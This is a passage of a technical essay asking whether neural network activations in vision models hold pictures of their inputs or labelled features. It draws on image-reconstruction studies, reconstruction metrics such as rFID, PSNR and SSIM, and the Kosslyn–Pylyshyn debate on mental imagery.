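# Do neural network activations hold pictures of their inputs or labelled features?

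## What would make an activation a picture, and what would make it a label?

An artificial neural network for vision processes an image through a series of layers. The image enters as an array of pixel values, and each layer computes a new array of numbers from the one it receives. The numbers a layer produces for the current image are its activations. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts these computations until the network's final output is useful. Researchers then have to work out what the activations between input and output represent, and in what form.

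Researchers have rebuilt recognisable images from activations alone, which suggests that a layer holds a picture of the input. They have also split activations into features, which are units or directions that respond to some property of images. They have given these features names such as "wheel" or "curve", which suggests that the layer holds a set of labelled entries. A third possibility is that the activations form a distributed code, a pattern spread over many numbers that is neither a picture nor a list of labels.

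The difference matters to anyone who audits a model by looking inside it. Suppose a hospital sends a contractor the activations of a scan classifier, believing they are abstract features that contain no patient images. If the contractor can rebuild the scans, the hospital has in effect sent the scans. Or suppose an inspector finds a feature labelled "wheel" in a driving system and concludes that the system recognises vehicles by their wheels. That conclusion could be wrong, because the label may fit the feature badly or the later layers may ignore the feature.

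### Layers, maps and tokens

A layer consists of units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every image.

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position. A three-by-three-pixel window slides across the image, and at each position the network computes a weighted sum of the values inside it. The sums form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights. A layer has many such sets of weights, so it produces a stack of maps, each called a channel. If an object moves left in the image, the values it produces move left in every map.

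The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix. This gives one vector per patch, called a patch token, so an image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² tokens. The network adds a position embedding to each token and sends the tokens through a series of blocks. The position embedding is a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. In each block, an attention step mixes some information from all the other tokens into each token, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it, so early detail can reach later blocks, although later additions may obscure it.

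The sequence also includes one token that does not correspond to any patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use its final state as a pooled vector, a single vector that summarises the whole image and has no grid of positions. Averaging all the patch tokens also produces a pooled vector.

A transformer has much less of the image's layout built into it than a convolutional network, where every layer works on local, two-dimensional neighbourhoods. The transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues receives its tokens as a one-dimensional sequence, and at the start of training its position embeddings carry no information about which patches are side by side. Apart from the cutting of the image into patches, the network has to learn the spatial relations from examples.

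Researchers often test whether activations contain a given property by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations while the network stays frozen. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used what amounts to a linear probe as a quick check on their models. They used least squares to find the matrix W that brings Wz closest to a target vector across the training images, where z is an image's frozen representation and the target's entries of 1 and −1 mark its class. If a probe succeeds on new images, a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the property. If it fails, the property may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

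What training rewards a network for keeping depends on its objective. The commonest ones work as follows.

- Classification rewards a high score for the correct category. Telling a thousand categories apart need not require the colour of the wall behind the dog.
- Image-text contrast trains an image encoder (the network that turns an image into activations) together with a text encoder, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones.
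- Self-distillation needs neither categories nor captions. Two copies of a network process different crops or distortions of one image, and training pushes the output of one copy towards that of the other, which is usually a slowly updated average of the first.
- Masked reconstruction hides part of the image and trains the network to predict the missing content, which puts a more direct premium on local detail.

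Developers also combine training objectives. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares two encoders of closely matched design, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP's developers used only a contrastive objective, to which SigLIP2's developers added captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction. All these objectives score the final output, so the intermediate activations can take any arrangement that produces a good score. We therefore can't tell from the objective whether a middle layer is pictorial.

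### 150,528 numbers in, 150,528 numbers out

Many deep layers have room for more than the gist of an image, although people often assume that a network must discard detail as it goes. Allakhverdov and colleagues give the example of an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A common encoder turns it into a grid of 14 by 14 tokens with 768 numbers each, which is also 150,528 numbers.

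The totals agree because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values and the token also has 768, a width Dosovitskiy and colleagues took from the language model BERT. The network's first step therefore multiplies the patch by a 768 × 768 matrix. If that matrix has an inverse, anyone who knows the weights can subtract the position embedding, multiply by the inverse and get the patch back exactly. Larger models have more numbers for each patch than the patch has values. ViT-Huge, the largest in the same paper, has 1,280 numbers for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, which has only 588 values.

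So the size of such a layer doesn't force it to discard detail. But the layer could still fill its 150,528 places with copies of a single number, so we can only find out how much of the image a real layer retains by measuring it.

A pooled vector, by contrast, has perhaps 768 numbers for the whole image. At 32 bits each, that is 24,576 bits, while the pixels take about 1.2 million bits at the usual 8 bits per value. A great many pixel arrays must therefore share each pooled vector. But this count doesn't show how much of a photograph is lost, because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like television static. Measuring that loss again requires experiments.

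The 14 × 14 × 768 array also helps explain why both "picture" and "label" come to mind, because it can be sliced in two ways. The values in one of the 768 channels form a small grid that a researcher can print in shades of grey. Allakhverdov and colleagues did this for four channels and reported that the slices visibly reproduce the original image. The values at one of the 196 positions form a column of 768 numbers about one patch, which look like entries that need names.

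### What the weights keep and what the activations hold

The phrase "stored labels" adds to the confusion because it blurs the difference between weights and activations. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a network whose units send signals to one another through modifiable connections, forming patterns of activation during processing. The connections, or weights, last, while the patterns of activation change with the input.

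If a vision model has a wheel detector, the detector is a set of weights that exists even when no image is present. Its activation is the number it produces for the current image, high for a bicycle and close to zero for a bowl of soup, and the next image overwrites it. "The network stores the label *wheel*" could therefore be a claim about what the network has learned or about how it represents a particular bicycle. The network doesn't contain the word on either reading, because labels in the sense of words or phrases for features come from people or another model.

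Reconstructing an input from the activations it produces is a way to learn how the network represents that input. It is not evidence that the weights contain a photograph from the training set, which would need a different experiment.

### Kosslyn's pictures and Pylyshyn's objection

Psychologists have already debated a version of this question about people. When someone visualises a horse, is the underlying representation more like a picture of a horse or a description of one? The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Imagery* describes this as a question about format, with the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn on the pictorial side and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn on the descriptive side.

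The format of a representation is how it is organised, as distinct from the information it carries. A drawing of a ball on a box and the sentence "the ball is on the box" carry some of the same information in different formats. Someone who knows only that the ball is on the box can't tell whether that information came from the drawing or the sentence. Similarly, a researcher who recovers an image from activations can't tell from the image alone whether the activations held a picture or labelled features.

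Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) offered a criterion for the pictorial format, which they called depictive. Any part of a depiction represents a part of the object. For example, the rear portion of an image of a car represents the rear of the car, whereas the word "my" in the phrase "my car" doesn't represent any part of the car. Points that are far apart on the object are also far apart in the depiction. A depiction must therefore show a shape at a particular size and orientation, which a list of words can leave unspecified.

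In a later definition, which Pylyshyn (2002) quotes at length in *Mental imagery*, Kosslyn allowed the space to be *functional* rather than physical, as with an array in a computer. The array's cells can be stored anywhere in memory, and they count as neighbours if the processes that read the array treat them as neighbours.

Kosslyn's side relied largely on reaction times for evidence. In one experiment that Kosslyn and colleagues describe, participants memorised a map of an island with seven objects on it, pictured the map, and mentally scanned from one object to another. They took longer when the objects were farther apart. Distance made no difference when other participants only had to decide whether an object was on the map, which didn't require consulting the image.

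Pylyshyn replied that people know it takes longer to look across a larger distance, and they reproduce what they know when an experimenter asks them to imagine looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* cites experiments that support this explanation, in which participants took longer to scan a distance marked as 80 miles than one marked as 20 miles, although the two were equally long on the map.

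His more basic objection concerns functional space, and it carries over to neural networks. Pylyshyn argues that the depictive claim explains something only if taken literally. If mental images lay on a real surface in the brain, the laws of motion would explain why crossing a longer distance takes longer. A matrix in a computer has no such constraint, because a program can jump from any cell to any other, and two cells are "adjacent" only because the modeller has stipulated it. The modeller could just as well keep a list of place names and stipulate that the program must pass through the names between any two. Pylyshyn concedes that this would be ad hoc, but no more so than the matrix. Sterelny reached a similar verdict in *The Imagery Debate* (1986). He found the idea of a depictive representation in the brain intelligible, but thought that Kosslyn's model had made it so in a way that lost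 its explanatory power.

The two camps disagree about whether the imagery debate is over. *The heterogeneity of mental representation* (Pearson and Kosslyn, 2015) is subtitled "Ending the imagery debate", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the debate as ongoing and its two sides as notoriously hard to reconcile.

Pylyshyn's objection seems right when applied to the grey-scale channel maps. He holds that arrays look like pictures because of how people lay them out on paper or on a screen, and a plotting program laid out each channel's 196 numbers that way. If a viewer sees a dog in the printout, this shows that the numbers vary across positions in a dog-like pattern, but not that the network treats those positions as a space.

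But researchers can also examine the operations that read a network's array, which the psychologists couldn't do for the mind. The next layer of a convolutional network reads neighbouring cells together, so shuffling the cells would break the network. Adjacency is built into how the network works, and no modeller has to assume it to fit the data. In a transformer, attention can connect any token with any other in a single step, so nearness matters only as much as the learned weights make it matter. Researchers can therefore test whether a network has a functional space. This access also weakens an argument from the psychologist John Anderson, who claimed in 1978 to have proved that the picture theory and the description theory could fit all the same evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers regard this as a case of the general rule that any theory survives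 any data if its defenders may add whatever assumptions they like. In a network, researchers can check those assumptions when they concern processing.

Pylyshyn points out that resemblance cannot determine what a representation is about, since a portrait of John's twin resembles John but does not refer to him. He also notes that a correspondence between parts is not enough to make something a picture, because any system that builds complex representations out of simpler ones has it. (Kosslyn's version is stricter and requires *any* part of the representation to represent a part of the object, however the representation is divided.) The definition therefore depends mostly on distance. An array of activations is a picture of the input to the extent that its parts stand for parts of the image and the processes that read the array preserve the distances among them.

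### Labels and distributed codes

A label stands for a property without sharing any of its structure. For example, a value of 4.2 on a wheel feature is not round, and half that value does not stand for half a wheel. If activations were lists of labels, each unit, or each direction in some set in activation space, would stand for one property that people could name.

Pictures and labels can coexist in one layer. A wheel detector in a convolutional network produces a map with high values where the wheels are. Each value is label-like in what it stands for, but the values are arranged like a picture. Some theorists of mental imagery also proposed hybrids, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the widespread belief that pictures, descriptions and hybrids of the two are the only options. The alternatives it discusses treat imagery as a kind of perceptual activity. For neural networks,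 the important alternative comes from the people who built them.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, begin with the most straightforward scheme, a local representation, which uses one computing element for each entity. They suggest that many people assumed this scheme was the best because it is easy to understand. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, points out that distributed representations have the advantage of generalising automatically, because when training changes the weights to take in something new about one concept, the change also affects other concepts with similar patterns.

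A toy case with two units shows how such a code can defeat both descriptions. Let r be how round an object is and d how red it is, and let the units compute

A = r + d and B = r − d.

For a grey ball (r = 1, d = 0), the activations are A = 1 and B = 1. For a red brick (r = 0, d = 1), they are A = 1 and B = −1. Unit A has the same value for both objects, so neither "round" nor "red" is a good name for it, and the two numbers are not laid out like a ball or a brick. Both features can still be recovered, since (A + B)/2 equals r and (A − B)/2 equals d. A linear probe for roundness would learn a weight of ½ for each unit.

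In this example, no single unit stands for roundness, but a direction in the space of the two activations does, so a change of axes recovers the labels. Researchers look for such directions in real layers with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. The search might fail because no small set of directions accounts for the activations, or because the directions respond to properties nobody has a word for. The layer would then be distributed in the stronger sense, and any list of labels would misdescribe it.

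### Four questions in one word

Calling activations a picture involves answering four questions. Can a researcher recover the image from the activations? Do they keep the image's layout? Do they split into parts that people can name, as one would expect if they were labelled features instead? Does the network use the information they contain?

A representation may allow the input to be recovered, keep its layout, consist of nameable parts, or affect what the model does, but having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. A compressed archive of a photograph gives back every pixel, although a given stretch of its bytes may not correspond to any patch of the photograph. A thumbnail keeps the layout but loses detail. The list "wheel, lower left; wheel, lower right; red frame" consists entirely of nameable parts, but it fits thousands of different photographs of bicycles. If a layer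 contained a perfect copy of its input, in its original arrangement, and the next layer multiplied that copy by zero, a researcher could recover the whole image even though it had no effect on what the model did.

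## How is an image rebuilt from activations, and how much comes back?

Researchers rebuild images from activations in two main ways. They can search for an image that produces the same activations, running the encoder again on each candidate, or they can train a second network, a decoder, to turn activations into pixels in a single pass. In 2015 and 2016 the two methods gave conflicting impressions of the same network, and the reasons for the conflict help us interpret the better scores researchers have obtained since.

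### Searching for a matching image

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Feature inversion adjusts the pixels of an image while the weights stay fixed. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked out a general version of the method. Let f(x) be the activations that an image x produces at the chosen layer, and let a = f(x₀) be the activations of the original image x₀. The search looks for the image x that minimises

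‖f(x) − a‖² / ‖a‖² + λR(x).

The first term adds up the squared differences between the candidate's activations and the target's, then divides by ‖a‖² to put layers with large and small activations on the same scale. R(x) penalizes images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the encoder on it and compute the mismatch and the penalty.
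3. Work out how a small change in each pixel would affect the total. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes this for a network's weights, can do the same for pixels.
4. Shift every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total, then go back to step 2.

Mahendran and Vedaldi repeat the loop for several hundred rounds and make the shifts smaller towards the end. The search uses the original photograph only through a.

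The penalty is necessary because a great many pixel arrays produce nearly the same activations, and most of them look like noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi use two penalties. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, after subtracting their mean, which keeps the values within a displayable range. The other, a form of total variation, compares each pixel with the neighbours to its right and below:

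Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2).

With β = 1, the standard version, isolated spikes appeared in the reconstructions. Setting β = 2 removed them but softened the edges. Both penalties are crude, because they encode only that pixel values stay within a range and that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They hold no information about specific objects such as dogs or wheels.

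The network was a close copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers, which keep a grid of positions, followed by three fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every value in the previous layer, so the grid disappears. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category.

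Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every stage of this network for 100 photographs that were not in its training data. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were photographically faithful but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were composed of parts similar, but not identical, to those in the original. A flamingo, for example, was reconstructed from the deepest layers as several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Some visual elements were still recognisable in reconstructions from the 1,000 category scores. Reconstructions from every layer kept the distinctive features of an abstract pattern, even though it belongs to none of the categories.

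These descriptions are based on looking at the pictures, but the error that Mahendran and Vedaldi report compares activations. It is the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the target's, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two photographs in the test set. The error was 10.0% for the first layer and 8.5% for the last, so by this measure the last layer was slightly easier to invert, although its reconstructions looked far less like the originals. A reconstruction can therefore match the target's activations closely and still be a poor copy of the image. When Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the weight of the total-variation penalty to a hundredth of its value, the last layer's error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs.

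### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, measured the error in pixels. They ran the frozen encoder on a large set of images, passed the activations to a decoder g, compared the decoder's output with the original image, and adjusted the decoder's weights w to reduce the difference. Over training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the decoder minimises

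Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ); w)‖².

Training the decoder is slow, but once trained it reconstructs a new image in about 5 milliseconds, while the search takes about 6 seconds. The search also requires the encoder's weights, because it calculates how each pixel affects each activation, whereas a decoder can be trained using only pairs of images and activations. In the example of the hospital that shares activations with a contractor, the contractor can't use either method directly with the activations alone, but can train a decoder if it can also run other scans through the encoder.

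Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using ImageNet's training images. The decoder for the 1,000 category scores passes them through three fully connected layers, rearranges the result into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels, and doubles the grid's width and height five times to produce a 128 × 128 pixel image.

The squared error has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If several images could have produced the same activations, the output with the lowest expected error is their average:

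g(a) = E[x | f(x) = a].

Suppose that, given the activations, a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 100. Outputting 50 always gives a squared error of 2,500, while outputting 0 gives an error of either 0 or 10,000, which averages 5,000. A decoder trained to minimise squared error therefore outputs grey, and it blurs an edge whose exact position varies among the possible images. For this reason, Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret blur as a sign of details that the activations don't determine.

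Their reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the input but lost some fine detail. Quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, where the pixel error was about twice that of the last convolutional layer. From there on the images were blurry, but objects still had the right colours and roughly the right positions.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested how much colour information reached the end of the network by changing the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate, the green one as a Granny Smith apple and the blue one as a croquet ball, and the decoder recovered each colour from the category scores. Colour evidently helps to tell some categories apart, so retaining it is useful for classification.

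### Why the search missed the colour

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same deep layers looked sharper but had lost both colour and position. The apple experiment shows that these layers do keep colour, at least for images like these, because a decoder given only the category "apple" would have had no basis for outputting blue.

The search probably missed the colour because colour changes the deepest activations only slightly. An image with the wrong colour can then match the target well, and the colour error can be too small to stand out from the mismatch that remains when the search ends. A trained decoder can learn to give these small differences a large weight. This explanation fits another result of Dosovitskiy and Brox, who found that most of the recoverable information in the last layer lay in the low scores of categories outside the network's top five.

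A poor reconstruction is weak evidence that a layer lacks some detail, because a better method may recover it. If a decoder reproduces the detail in an image it wasn't trained on, that is stronger evidence that the layer holds it, as long as the decoder couldn't have guessed it from what photographs usually look like.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also estimated how much detail AlexNet had lost because of its training objective. They trained a second set of encoders and decoders with the same design, this time adjusting the encoder's weights as well to improve reconstruction. These systems rebuilt the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than those from the original AlexNet. The size of the layers therefore accounts for only part of the loss, since they could hold more of the image than they kept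 after training for classification.

### SigLIP against SigLIP2

Recent work applies trained decoders to vision transformers. Allakhverdov and colleagues used a decoder with four transformer blocks followed by upsampling layers, and trained it with a squared pixel error like that of Dosovitskiy and Brox. They trained it on 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and held back another 4,000 for validation. They divided each patch token from the encoder's last layer by its length, so the decoder received only the token's direction.

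To test whether an encoder's training objective affects how much of the image survives, they compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, which has three objectives in addition to the contrastive one. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes they tested, from 224 to 512 pixels on a side.

To judge which reconstructions were better, Allakhverdov and colleagues ran each one and its original through another encoder, either CLIP (an image-text model) or a large version of SigLIP2, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Because this score doesn't measure pixel error, a slightly wrong shade or a displaced texture may lower it only slightly.

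They plot these similarities and test the differences for significance. Every p-value is below 0.01, and most are far smaller, down to around 10⁻¹²³ in one test. A p-value depends on how consistent a difference is as well as how large, so with 1,000 images, a small advantage that appears in nearly all of them is enough to produce a tiny p-value. The tests make it very unlikely that SigLIP2's advantage is a fluke of the sample, but they don't measure how much more of each image it retains.

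The two encoders also differ in their training data. SigLIP was trained on the English-only part of a large web collection, and SigLIP2 on a multilingual part. Allakhverdov and colleagues describe the encoders as differing only in their objective, though they acknowledge the difference in data and argue that the two parts have the same source and a similar overall distribution. I expect the objective to matter more than the language of the captions, since masked prediction and self-distillation reward local detail more directly. But the comparison can't separate the two effects or show which of the three added objectives helped.

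Larger input images also gave better reconstructions. A likely reason is that a patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers a smaller part of the scene when the image is larger, and so contains less to encode. The amount of numbers the encoder has for each pixel can't explain the improvement, because it is the same at every image size.

### Representation autoencoders and rFID

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, decoded activations in order to generate images. Many image generators first produce a compact array of numbers, which a decoder turns into pixels. The decoder usually comes from an image compressor such as SD-VAE, whose encoder and decoder were trained together to reconstruct images. Zheng and colleagues replaced the compressor's encoder with a frozen one that other researchers had trained for other purposes, and trained a new decoder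 to go with it. They call this combination a representation autoencoder, or RAE. Many in the field had assumed that it would not work well, because encoders trained to capture an image's meaning would have dropped the detail.

Their decoder minimises a sum of three terms, where x̂ is the reconstruction of x:

L1(x̂, x) + ω₁ LPIPS(x̂, x) + ω₂ GAN(x̂, x).

L1 is the absolute difference between the pixels. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce in another pretrained network, which makes it more sensitive to texture than to exact pixel values. For the GAN term, a further network learns to tell reconstructions from real photographs, and the decoder learns to make them harder to tell apart. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ balance the terms. (Zheng and colleagues multiply the last one by an additional scaling factor.)

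The GAN term penalizes blurred averages because they are easy to tell from photographs. This pushes the decoder to produce one sharp, plausible version of whatever the activations leave open. Blur marked the uncertain parts of the image when Dosovitskiy and Brox used squared error, but with the GAN term those parts may look as sharp as the rest, so a sharp detail may not have come from the activations.

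Zheng and colleagues tested three encoders on ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels. They report rFID, a reconstruction score where lower is better, and the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the image's category from the same activations.

| Encoder | Main training objective | Numbers per image | rFID | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | masked reconstruction | 196,608 | 0.16 | 68.0% |
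| DINOv2 | self-distillation | 196,608 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | image-text contrast, with others | 196,608 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | reconstruction | 4,096 | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three frozen encoders scored better than the compressor. To see what that means, we need to know how rFID works. It is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard score for image generators, applied to reconstructions. The researcher passes all the original images through a pretrained classification network and records the mean μ₁ and the covariance matrix Σ₁ of the resulting vectors. The reconstructions give μ₂ and Σ₂ in the same way. The score is

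‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

which is zero when the two collections have the same mean and covariance.

This formula doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. Suppose a faulty decoder returned the wrong photograph for every image, but used each photograph in the collection exactly once. The rFID would be zero even though no image had been reconstructed correctly. Zheng and colleagues' decoders are unlikely to do this, since their training penalises pixel differences. But a low rFID shows only that the classification network's activations for the reconstructions, taken together, are statistically similar to those for real photographs, not that a particular detail, such as the lettering on a sign, is right.

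The comparison with SD-VAE is also uneven. SD-VAE compresses each image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per position, or 4,096 numbers. The three encoders give the decoder 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, which is 48 times as many. The original image has the same number of values, so the encoders did not have to compress anything. The result is still informative, because nobody trained DINOv2 or SigLIP2 to make their tokens decodable, and they could have lost the detail anyway.

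The ranking can reverse when researchers compare images one by one. *The Domain Is a Residue* (Deixelberger and Steinberger, 2026) reports a mean absolute error of 0.113 for reconstructions from DINOv2 features, compared with 0.042 and 0.061 for two newer image compressors. DINOv2 had the highest error even though its grid held 786,432 numbers per image, 24 times the 32,768 stored by the compressor with the lowest error.

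Deixelberger and Steinberger conclude that many images share one DINOv2 feature map, which determines what is in the scene but only partly determines how it looks. That may well be true, but their setup put DINOv2 at a disadvantage, which could explain some of its extra error. DINOv2 received images shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels, while the output was 1,024 by 1,024, and the decoder was built on an image generator that can supply an appearance of its own.

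Among the three frozen encoders in the table, MAE gave the best reconstructions but had the lowest linear-probe accuracy. DINOv2 did better than SigLIP2 on both scores, so an encoder that preserves more detail doesn't always capture less meaning.

A linear probe on SD-VAE's 4,096 numbers finds the right category only 8% of the time, although the decoder can rebuild a good likeness of the image from the same numbers. A strong classifier could presumably name the category far more often from the rebuilt image. The information about the category is therefore largely present, but a weighted sum can't extract it. With an encoder such as DINOv2, a weighted sum can extract the category, and the activations still hold enough information to rebuild a recognisable image.

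The scores depend on the decoder too. Zheng and colleagues got an rFID of 0.58 from the same DINOv2 activations with their smallest decoder, 0.50 with a larger one and 0.49 with the largest. The encoder's size mattered less. The small, base and large versions of DINOv2, which have 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per token, scored 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52.

### From one layer to 23

Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, changed what the decoder receives. The original RAE used only the encoder's last layer. Their version, RAEv2, adds up the tokens from the last K layers, position by position:

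z = z(L−K+1) + … + z(L),

where L is the number of layers and z(ℓ) is the grid of tokens after layer ℓ. The sum has the same shape as a single layer, and the encoder's weights stay as they were.

Singh and colleagues report scores that compare each reconstruction with its own original. One of them is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE).

M is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR is better, and each additional 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. The original RAE, which used the last layer of the base-size DINOv2, reached 18.93 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 11% of the range from black to white. RAEv2, which used 23 layers of DINOv3-L, reached 27.03 decibels, a typical error of about 4.5%.

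However, DINOv3-L is newer and larger than the other encoder, with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token instead of 768, so the comparison mixes the effect of adding layers with the effect of changing the encoder. Singh and colleagues also varied K within DINOv3-L, which is a fairer test.

| Layers added up (DINOv3-L) | PSNR in decibels | SSIM | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.44 | 0.502 | 0.53 |
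| 4 | 20.50 | 0.545 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 21.92 | 0.605 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 23.30 | 0.663 | 0.26 |
| 23 | 27.03 | 0.806 | 0.18 |

Going from two layers to 23 with the same encoder cuts the squared error to less than a fifth of its original value. Most of the headline improvement therefore seems to come from the additional layers.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, also compares image with image. It moves a small window across both images and computes at each position

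(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightnesses inside the window, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by almost zero. The first factor compares brightness. The second is high when light and dark vary together and by similar amounts. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Blurring an image lowers the SSIM because it removes variation inside the windows, even though it may leave the average brightness nearly unchanged.

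Why does adding layers help so much? Since each transformer block adds its result to the token, the token after layer ℓ is e + u₁ + … + u(ℓ), where e is the token at the start and u₁, u₂ and so on are the additions. Adding up layers 2 to 24 then gives

23e + 23u₁ + 23u₂ + 22u₃ + … + u₂₄.

The starting token, which comes directly from the pixels of the patch, counts 23 times in this sum, while the last addition counts once. In the final layer alone, everything counts once. The sum therefore gives more weight to the early contributions, which are closest to the pixels. This calculation is approximate because the system rescales tokens before decoding them, but it fits the results of Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*. They measured how much each layer of DINOv3-L adds to the PSNR, averaged over many random orders of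 adding the layers, and found that the five earliest layers contributed most.

The result also limits what we can conclude about any one layer from the figure of 27.03 decibels, which describes what the encoder holds at some point in its layers, not necessarily the last. The encoder computes its last layer entirely from the earlier ones, so that layer can't contain anything about the image that they lack, and it may have lost detail that they contain. Someone who obtains only the final tokens can't compute the sum.

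The category remains easy to read from the sum. Singh and colleagues' linear probes reached 85.24% accuracy on the sum of 23 layers, against 85.39% on the last layer alone. A single array of the usual size can therefore be used both to rebuild the image fairly closely and to read its category with a linear probe.

The PSNR can exceed 27 decibels without any change to the encoder. When Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder on more images, the PSNR for 23 layers rose to 29.13 and the SSIM to 0.86. The decoder may have learned to extract more from the activations, learned more about what photographs look like, or both. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

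Du and colleagues' results show that the metrics can disagree. They trained a new decoder for the 23-layer sum on averages of randomly chosen layers, so that it would rely less on any particular one, and then tested it on all the layers together. Compared with a standard decoder given the same activations from the same encoder, it raised the PSNR from 27.04 to 27.52 and the SSIM from 0.806 to 0.826, but its rFID worsened from 0.18 to 0.42. PSNR and SSIM are the relevant measures of how much of an image comes back, because they compare each reconstruction with its original, while rFID compares the whole collection of reconstructions with the collection of originals.

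The same experiment shows how easily we can mistake a property of the decoder for a property of the activations. Leaving a single early layer out of the sum reduced reconstruction quality by up to 3 decibels with the standard decoder, but by less than 0.5 with the new one. Most of the information the new decoder used was therefore available from the other layers. The standard decoder's result alone would have suggested that the early layer held detail found nowhere else.

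### Vectors without a grid

All these recent results come from full grids of tokens. Singh and colleagues even discard the token that summarises the whole image before they decode. A pooled vector is much smaller, so we can't assume that an image could be rebuilt from it comparably well.

The evidence on vectors without a spatial grid comes from AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which output 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 numbers. The two early studies found that these vectors lose fine detail, but that a decoder can still recover colours and the approximate positions of large objects, even from the 1,000 category scores.

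A modern pooled vector might retain either less or more than this. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in the grid below it, so it can encode where an object was. Averaging patch tokens gives the same result in any order, so the object's location survives only if the tokens themselves carry it, which they may do through their position embeddings. But today's encoders and decoders are much stronger than those of 2016, and the decoder may have caused some of the blur in the AlexNet reconstructions.

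A current decoder with a GAN term produces sharp pictures even where the pooled vector doesn't determine the details, so a sharp reconstruction would not show that the vector holds them. A researcher would have to compare each reconstruction with its original, especially in the details that vary between otherwise similar photographs. A hospital that shares one pooled vector per scan probably reveals less than one that shares the whole grid, but the AlexNet results don't show how much less.

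## How much of a rebuilt image comes from the decoder?

A reconstruction combines what the activations determine about the original image with the decoder's prior, which is what the decoder has learned from other images about how images usually look. If the prior is strong, the result can look convincing even when the activations determine very little. To learn about the activations, researchers therefore have to find out how much of the picture the decoder would have produced without them.

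### Red cars, blue cars and purple cars

Let X be the image, A its activations and X̂ the reconstruction. The mutual information I(X; A) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about X. If the decoder works from A alone, then

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; A).

Under the data-processing inequality, no processing of the activations can create information about the input image that the activations lack. A decoder can still add plausible detail, but the added detail gives no information about which image went in.

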